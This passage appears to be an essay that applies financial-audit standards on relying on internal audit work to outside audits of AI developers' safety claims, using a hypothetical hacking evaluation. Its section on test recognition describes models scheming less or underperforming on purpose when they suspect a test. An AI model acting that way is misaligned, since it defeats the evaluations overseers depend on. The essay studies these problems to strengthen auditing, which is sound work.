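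METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is closer to the decision that ISA 610 deals with, because METR started from Anthropic's own evidence and reasoning about the risk that its models would engage in sabotage. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At that level, an auditor generally has some non-public information about one system but takes the company's statements "largely at face value". Such an audit can't detect deliberate concealment, or gaps between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do.

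The classification needs some care because three of the paper's authors work at METR and because METR, according to Schuett, sees itself as a research organisation and not an auditor. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

Brundage and colleagues mention two other early examples. Outside reviewers examined the safety work behind OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. A rival developer has the necessary skill and little reason to flatter. But an accounting firm in its position would fail any ordinary test of independence, because the rival competes with the company it is assessing and, when the assessments are mutual, may hope for lenient treatment in return.

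### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's main argument for internal audit is that it helps the board judge what executives tell it. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, the head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out that the method behind it is flawed.

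Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. The case shows how much can depend on what a board knows, though Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

He suggests that internal auditors could ask why the developer tested for some capabilities and not others. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to see how well the results generalise. They could sit in on discussions of results and challenge biased interpretations, or hire outside specialists to attack the developer's security. To find out whether the developer follows its safety framework, they could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

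Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the people doing it can spot ineffective practices. The last limitation may be especially serious at an AI developer, because an internal auditor who can judge a hacking test could probably also get a job building models.

Internal auditors could also rely on outside assurance work, the reverse of the reliance ISA 610 covers. Schuett cites the IIA's Standard 9.5, under which the head of internal audit must coordinate with other providers of assurance, inside and outside the company, and consider relying on their work. An internal auditor at the imaginary developer might therefore base a conclusion about hacking on METR's tests. If an external auditor then used both that conclusion and METR's report, it would count the same evidence twice.

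Gomez and colleagues also ask what internal auditors should be allowed to see. Access to code, logs and test results improves their conclusions, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. One option is tiered access, in which an internal head of audit sees the most sensitive material and outside specialists see only what they need. An external auditor would then want to know whether the specialists saw enough to support their conclusions.

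### Brundage's levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent outsiders use non-public information to audit AI developers' safety and security claims. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
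|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | That the areas sampled are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the monitoring systems work as intended | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Very little, since the audit is designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

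They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think audits at the two highest levels are not yet possible. The accord, as reported, doesn't specify a level of assurance, so two companies could both report passing an audit even if one auditor had spent three weeks and the other nine months.

AAL-2 is closest to how accountants use internal audit work. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. At the imaginary developer, this might mean rerunning 50 of the 200 hacking tasks. The auditor would also run its own tests and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud or problems outside the sample.

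They want auditors to know how the company produces its documents and what incentives the writers had, because this indicates how much to trust the contents. ISA 610 requires the auditor to assess the internal function before using any of its work, but they don't propose an equivalent requirement. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite IAASB and PCAOB auditing standards as precedents.

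Brundage and colleagues discuss internal audit only in a footnote, where they consider it not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. They do not settle whether an outside auditor could use internal auditors' work as part of its evidence, as ISA 610 allows.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part it examined, which they call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might confirm the exact score on the hacking tasks while the developer's own engineers use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Changes to a model's tools or filters after the audit could have a similar effect. An auditor who relies on internal findings also relies on the developer's choice of what to test, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and widen the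 audit as they go.

They also worry about auditors' financial ties to the developer. They propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the developer and that the fee not depend on the result. But an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. Under the accord, the six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

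## Which criteria carry over to AI safety findings

An outside auditor of AI safety could borrow the tests in ISA 610 and AS 2605 to decide whether to rely on a developer's own work. The argument for doing so is an inference from auditing practice and from research on AI. It has four premises:

1. Internal teams that meet the criteria do more reliable work than teams that don't.
2. An outsider can find out whether a team meets them.
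3. An auditor can separate the routine work behind a safety finding from the significant judgments.
4. An auditor can repeat a sample of the work.

All four hold fairly well for a retailer's stock count. At an AI developer, some hold much better than others.

### Whether the criteria predict reliable work

The evidence comes from accounting. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues found in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) that internal audit monitors financial reporting effectively only where it is both competent and independent. This fits the rule that strength in one can't offset weakness in the other. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* (2023) used LinkedIn data on individual internal auditors and found that companies with larger, more experienced and better educated internal audit functions had fewer misstatements and fewer material weaknesses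 (serious gaps in financial controls). These are correlations, and well-run companies may have both better internal auditors and better accounts.

The criteria seem to predict reliability on average, with exceptions that depend on the company. According to *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence*, companies don't get the benefits of a competent, independent internal audit function when the chief executive helps to appoint its head. A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, first found that better internal audit was associated with more abnormal accruals, a common sign of poorer reporting. The relationship reversed when the researchers left out companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections.

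None of these studies measured safety work at AI developers. Their findings may still apply there, because a reviewer who can't find a problem, or can't report it, will plausibly produce unreliable findings in any field. But nobody has a record of wrong safety findings to test this against.

### What an outsider can see

AI developers have reporting lines, employment contracts and committee minutes, just as retailers do, but these are hard for outsiders to see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. An evaluator with that access could find out whether the head of internal audit meets the board, and whether anyone rewrites the internal audit reports before the board sees them.

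Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from developers' own use of AI, such as poor monitoring of AI agents, so using the same access to assess internal auditors extends their proposal. The first pilot, in March 2026, was small. One evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

An auditor with only an ordinary user's access can't assess the internal team, so by ISA 610's logic the auditor should use none of the team's work, even if it is good.

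### Objectivity when staff own shares

Most of the factors for objectivity need no adjustment. A head of internal audit who reports to the executive in charge of releasing models is in a similar position to one who reports to the retailer's chief operating officer, so the outside auditor should look for the same safeguards.

Freedom to speak to outsiders matters as much as before, but it is harder to assess because an AI developer may have good reasons to protect a training method, whereas the retailer has few good reasons to hide a stock report from its external auditor. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. An auditor could apply the same rule to internal audit reports and count an unexplained refusal against the internal audit function.

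A newer problem is that internal auditors may own shares in the AI company they audit. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have made about $14 billion from selling shares. OpenAI employees received more than $9 billion of it, through at least eight sales in five years. Suppose an internal auditor holds $3 million of shares, and an adverse finding would delay a release and cut the shares' value by 5%. Reporting it would cost her $150,000, even if a board committee sets her salary.

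The IAASB doesn't count pay as a threat if colleagues get the same terms. At a developer where most staff hold shares, that exemption would cover almost everyone, so an outside auditor shouldn't carry it over. The developer could remove much of this threat by paying its internal auditors in cash and having them sell the shares they already hold.

An experiment suggests that share ownership should worry the auditor most when the internal auditor's work is subjective. Dezoort, Houston and Peters (2001), in *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role*, asked 76 external auditors to plan work at companies whose internal auditors had either a fixed salary or incentive pay. Incentive pay made the external auditors rely less on internal audit's valuation of inventory, which is subjective, but did not reduce their reliance on its tests of controls. The experiment measured how external auditors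 react, not how biased internal auditors become. The distinction still makes sense, because an internal auditor who owns shares has little room to bias a count of completed hacking tasks but much more when she judges whether a filter is good enough.

Release dates add another kind of pressure. The retailer's year end falls on the same day whatever its auditors find, while an AI developer chooses when to release a model and may be racing a competitor. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was dangerously outrunning human control. Staff also accused management of putting the technology race above safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). These are accusations, but an auditor could check the developer's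 records for evidence of the pressure, such as how often an adverse finding has delayed a release and whether the developer announced the date before its testers had finished.

### Competence when the insiders know more

An external auditor who assesses the retailer's internal auditors usually knows as much about auditing as they do, but the people who are best at drawing out an AI model's hacking ability may all work for its developer or the developer's rivals.

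An auditor can judge an internal team more skilled than itself, just as a weak chess player can see who wins a game. It could set the team problems with known answers. Researchers already build "model organisms", which are models trained to show a particular trait for study, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). An auditor might give the internal team ten small models, tell it that three have been trained to hide a hacking skill, and ask which three. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right. But a team could pass this test and still miss a better-hidden skill in a much larger model.

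Another option is to pool outside expertise. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several evaluation organisations where necessary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm sells AI assurance, but her point seems right. Pooling helps when the necessary knowledge is spread across several outsiders, but not when only insiders have it.

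If neither approach works, the auditor should give a narrower opinion. The auditor might confirm that the developer ran its tests as described, but say that it couldn't judge whether they were good enough. Accepting the insiders' conclusion because they are the experts would contradict the competence test, since the auditor would be relying on the team's skill without being able to assess it.

Outside auditors may also rely on AI when they have too few people. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. An auditor that does this must also test the competence of its own tools.

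### A systematic approach when the tests keep changing

A retailer can count stock the same way for twenty years, but AI testers may have to replace a set of tasks as soon as a new model completes nearly all of them. Their methods are also unsettled. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while many questions remained about the state of the science.

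ISA 610 requires external auditors to evaluate whether internal auditors have adequate written procedures and use them. An AI developer's team can't promise to keep the same procedures, but it can change them in an orderly way. Before a test, it could write down the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of tries and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. It could then record every change and the reason for it.

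When the team replaces a test, it should also run the old and new versions on the same model. Suppose the previous model completed 60% of the old tasks and the new model completes 12% of a harder set. Without results from the same model on both tests, nobody can tell whether hacking ability has risen or fallen, or where to set the threshold on the new set.

The requirement for adequate records is probably the most useful of the criteria. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models. Only 14 had enough evidence to reconstruct a past claim. Many of the other 110 had the code for running the test but lacked the original observations, the graders' decisions or a reliable link between the evidence and the claim. Developers may keep better files than a public collection. But an internal team that can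 rerun its tests and can't show the original results has the same problem as internal auditors with poorly documented work, and an auditor applying ISA 610 strictly would reject its work.

A disciplined approach is weaker evidence at an AI developer than at the retailer, where the external auditor can compare the internal auditors' procedures with established ways of counting stock. The AI developer's team may follow its plan perfectly and still use a method that misses what matters, and the external auditor has fewer established methods to compare it with.

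### Judgments the outside auditor should keep

An auditor can use internal work at an AI developer only if it can tell the routine parts of a finding from the judgments. Even scoring can involve judgment. Qin and Tong counted the successful attacks in one set of tests on AI models in several documented ways. On the published count, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On another count, which the researchers treat as disputed, the figures were 32% and 20%, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did best on both counts. An auditor should therefore read the scoring rule before treating a score as a routine count.

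No standard specifies which judgments an outside auditor of AI safety should make itself rather than delegate. The table lists some proposed by analogy with ISA 610's list for financial audits.

| Judgment in a financial audit | Closest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Risks of material misstatement | Which serious harms the model could plausibly help to cause |
| Sufficiency of tests | Whether testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability |
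| Significant accounting estimates | Whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards suffice |
| Adequacy of disclosures | Whether the published summary tells readers what the tests left out |

The reasons for external auditors to make these judgments themselves are the same as in a financial audit. One reason is that nobody can check a judgment about safeguards by redoing a sample of it.

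### The case against reserving them

Outside auditors may be worse at these judgments than the internal team, but adding their review could still reduce the number of dangerous models cleared. Suppose the internal team wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and the outside auditor wrongly clears 30%. The developer would still make its own decision, so a dangerous model would have to get past both. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 3% would, compared with 30% if the auditor's judgment replaced the team's. There would also be more false alarms, because either side could hold up a safe model.

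A subtler objection is that capability judgments can be checked against events sooner than many accounting estimates. Within weeks of a release, users may show that a model can do something its developer thought it couldn't. At about three major releases a year, an internal team would have a record of ten judgments in a little over three years, and an auditor might come to trust the team. This weakens the case for a permanent ban. But the record would be one-sided, because a successful attack proves the team wrong, while a few weeks without a reported attack may mean only that nobody tried hard or nobody noticed.

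Reserving the judgments for the auditor could also make it unclear who is responsible for releasing a model, if executives treated the auditor's opinion as permission. Financial audits deal with this by keeping management responsible for the accounts and the auditor responsible for the opinion. AI safety audits could divide responsibility the same way, with the developer deciding whether to release the model and the auditor deciding only what it can conclude about the risk.

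The outside auditor should probably keep the judgments about both thresholds and safeguards for now. The case is stronger for safeguards, because whether they are good enough depends on who might attack them and how much harm would be acceptable, while a clearly written threshold leaves less room for dispute.

### Repeating an AI test

Reperformance at the retailer mostly requires time. An outside auditor of an AI model also needs the right version of the model, with the same tools and settings, and may not get them. In the OpenAI investigation, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

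Computing costs matter too. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $50, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks cost $100,000, a third of Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. Ten attempts at each task in a sample of 50 would cost $25,000.

Even with full access, an auditor can't learn what happened in the original run by doing a new one. Qin and Tong point out that a new run creates new evidence, which bears on a new question. The auditor needs to check the original outputs to see whether the internal team reported them correctly, and rerun the tests to see whether the result can be reproduced.

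Random variation makes the comparison harder. If the external auditor and the retailer's internal auditors disagree about whether a payroll form has a signature, one of them is wrong. But if a model completes a task 30% of the time, two careful testers who each try once will get different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The auditor should compare success rates over many attempts rather than treat every disagreement as a mistake.

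*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy on a single try can overstate a model's consistency. The Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers to each of the four variants, 16 in all, those models averaged 85.8%.

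If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The questions were simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about hacking. But the study shows why an auditor has to ask how many tries a score allows. An attacker may need only one success, and a model that completes a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. A single-try score can therefore understate a dangerous ability. It can also overstate a safeguard, because a filter that blocks attacks has to work every time.

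### When a model recognises a test

More repetition doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity in their title as the difference between how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions (*P*<sub>T</sub>) and in conditions like ordinary use (*P*<sub>D</sub>):

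ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

They prove that an average score can't reveal this difference, using two imaginary models. One shows the behaviour every time in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both average 50% over an equal mix of the two conditions, but ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. An auditor who runs only tests is in a worse position, because extra runs make the estimate of *P*<sub>T</sub> more precise but give no information about *P*<sub>D</sub>.

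The damage depends on what the developer claims. A claim that a model can do something still holds, because the model did it. A claim about how often the model does something becomes weaker. A claim that a behaviour stays below a threshold may be false. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests against a limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

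This suggests that an auditor should check findings that favour the developer more closely than findings against it. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that fails may be either unable to do it or holding back.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the study found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that the right behaviour might be to refuse, then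 carried on with the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews other experiments in which the effects differed in size and direction between models, including one that found at most small effects.

The effect varies too much for an auditor to correct for it by adding a fixed margin. The auditor could disguise some tests as ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure, TRACE, that reports a restricted claim instead of a single score. For a hacking test, that might mean reporting how the model performed under the conditions tested and making no claim about what it can't do.

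### One finding from start to finish

Suppose the imaginary developer's safety framework requires extra protections once a model can complete 25% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. The testing team runs each task once, and the model completes 24, or 12%. The developer's internal auditors review the team's work and tell the board, "This model is below the cyber threshold."

The outside auditor first assesses the internal auditors. They report to a board committee, which sets their pay, and they are paid in cash. They grade hacking attempts accurately when the outside auditor gives them examples with known answers, and they keep dated plans and complete records. They pass all three tests for this work, though none of them is an expert in getting the best performance out of a model.

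The auditor then divides up the finding.

| Part of the finding | Internal evidence | What the outside auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran all 200 tasks | Logs reviewed by internal audit | Uses the review after checking some logs |
| The tested model is the one for release | Internal audit's comparison of the two | Repeats the comparison |
| The model completed 24 tasks | Internal audit's regrading of 60 attempts | Repeats 25 of the 60 and reruns 50 tasks |
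| The tasks cover the attacks that matter | The testing team's reasons for choosing them | Decides |
| The testers tried hard enough | Notes on the instructions and tools | Decides |
| The model is below the threshold | Internal audit's conclusion | Decides |

The auditor's checks confirm the routine work. The auditor agrees with all 25 grades. It also runs 50 randomly chosen tasks ten times each, and the model succeeds in 60 of the 500 attempts, again 12%.

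But the successes are spread over 14 of the 50 tasks, so the model can complete 28% of the sample if it has ten tries. The framework has no rule for how many tries to count. With only 50 tasks, 28% is too close to the threshold to show whether the model has crossed it, but the result is cause for concern.

The auditor also doubts that the testers tried hard enough, because they gave the model few software tools. It hires specialists who run all 200 tasks with better instructions and more tools. The model completes 60, or 30%, on a single try. The auditor concludes that the model is above the threshold and that the internal report's conclusion was wrong, although all its numbers were right.

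This conclusion holds even if the model recognized that it was being tested, because the model has shown that it can do the tasks. If the specialists had reached only 15%, the auditor would have had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The auditor might then have reported that the model stayed below 25% in the conditions tested, without claiming that it would do so in all conditions.

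The developer now needs its extra protections, and the auditor has to decide whether they are adequate. The auditor can use internal audit's record of which attacks the testers tried, but one round of testing may not be enough. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI systems that attack and repair software, found that further attacks exposed vulnerabilities the initial tests had missed. It recommends non-public tasks and repeated security testing, and the auditor would be sensible to use both before accepting a filter.

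By using the internal work, the auditor avoided checking every log and regrading every attempt, but still had to make all the judgments, which decided the result in this case.

### No agreed framework or materiality level

Financial auditors measure accounts against known criteria. In an audit of internal control, the PCAOB requires the auditor to use the same recognised control framework as management and the same materiality considerations as in the financial audit. AI safety has no equivalent criteria. Desai objects that the White House accord doesn't define what independence requires or say how to handle conflicts of interest.

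An auditor can partly get round this by using the developer's own published threshold. Illinois' SB 315 is a step toward this. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules, which include publishing a safety framework. However, a developer can set itself a lenient threshold. The auditor should then say that the model meets the developer's threshold and add, if necessary, that the threshold is too high.

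The lack of an agreed framework also matters less for assessing internal auditors than for reaching the final conclusion. An external auditor can check who sets an internal auditor's pay, or whether she kept her records, without an agreed definition of a safe model. But deciding whether safeguards suffice requires some standard, and without one the external auditor has reason to be wary of letting the company's staff set it.

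To judge materiality, the auditor could ask how large an error would change the conclusion. The model in the example completed 24 tasks and the threshold was 50, so a grading error on two tasks wouldn't have mattered, though a single error would have if the model had completed 49. This works for numerical thresholds, but it is little help in deciding how many successful attacks on a filter are too many.

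### Severe harm and low-risk areas

External auditors rely most on internal audit work where the risk is low. If a mistake about an AI model's hacking ability could cause billions of dollars of damage, there may be no low-risk area where an external auditor could rely on others' work.

The arithmetic of audit risk supports this objection. Suppose an auditor will accept only a 0.1% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and before testing puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 50%. If the auditor works alone, its tests must catch 99.8% of dangerous models. If it also uses internal work that misses 30% of them, its own tests must still catch about 99.3%, so the internal work hardly reduces what the auditor has to do.

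For significant risks, ISA 610 lets the external auditor use internal audit work only for procedures that involve limited judgment. Checking that staff ran 200 tasks takes little judgment, even when the subject is dangerous. An external auditor who spends less time on logs has more time to try to elicit the model's abilities. Internal auditors can also report where they had trouble, and the external auditor can use that information without relying on their conclusions.

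This answers only part of the objection. It justifies limited reliance on internal work, but not the reliance AS 2605 allows for assets such as newly bought forklift trucks, where the auditor may do no direct testing. For severe risks, an outside auditor should always do some of the testing itself, so relying on internal work will save less than it does in a financial audit.

### Shared blind spots

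Internal and outside testers may make the same mistakes because they read the same research, use many of the same tests and may use the same AI models to grade results. Many AI models can share a blind spot. In one group of spatial puzzles reported by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed on the same variant, while the group's other three questions caused few failures.

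Suppose an internal team and an outside auditor each miss 20% of dangerous abilities, and half of each one's misses come from the same gap in their tests. About 11% of dangerous abilities would then escape both of them, nearly three times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

An auditor who ignored the internal work would still face this problem, since it might pick the same tests on its own. But relying on that work makes the problem worse, because the auditor starts from the developer's choice of what to look for. The best response is probably to write its own list of possible attacks before reading the internal report, use some non-public tasks, and bring in some specialists from outside the usual circle of AI testers. The auditor would then be more likely to notice what the internal team left out,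 though it still couldn't test for an attack nobody had thought of.
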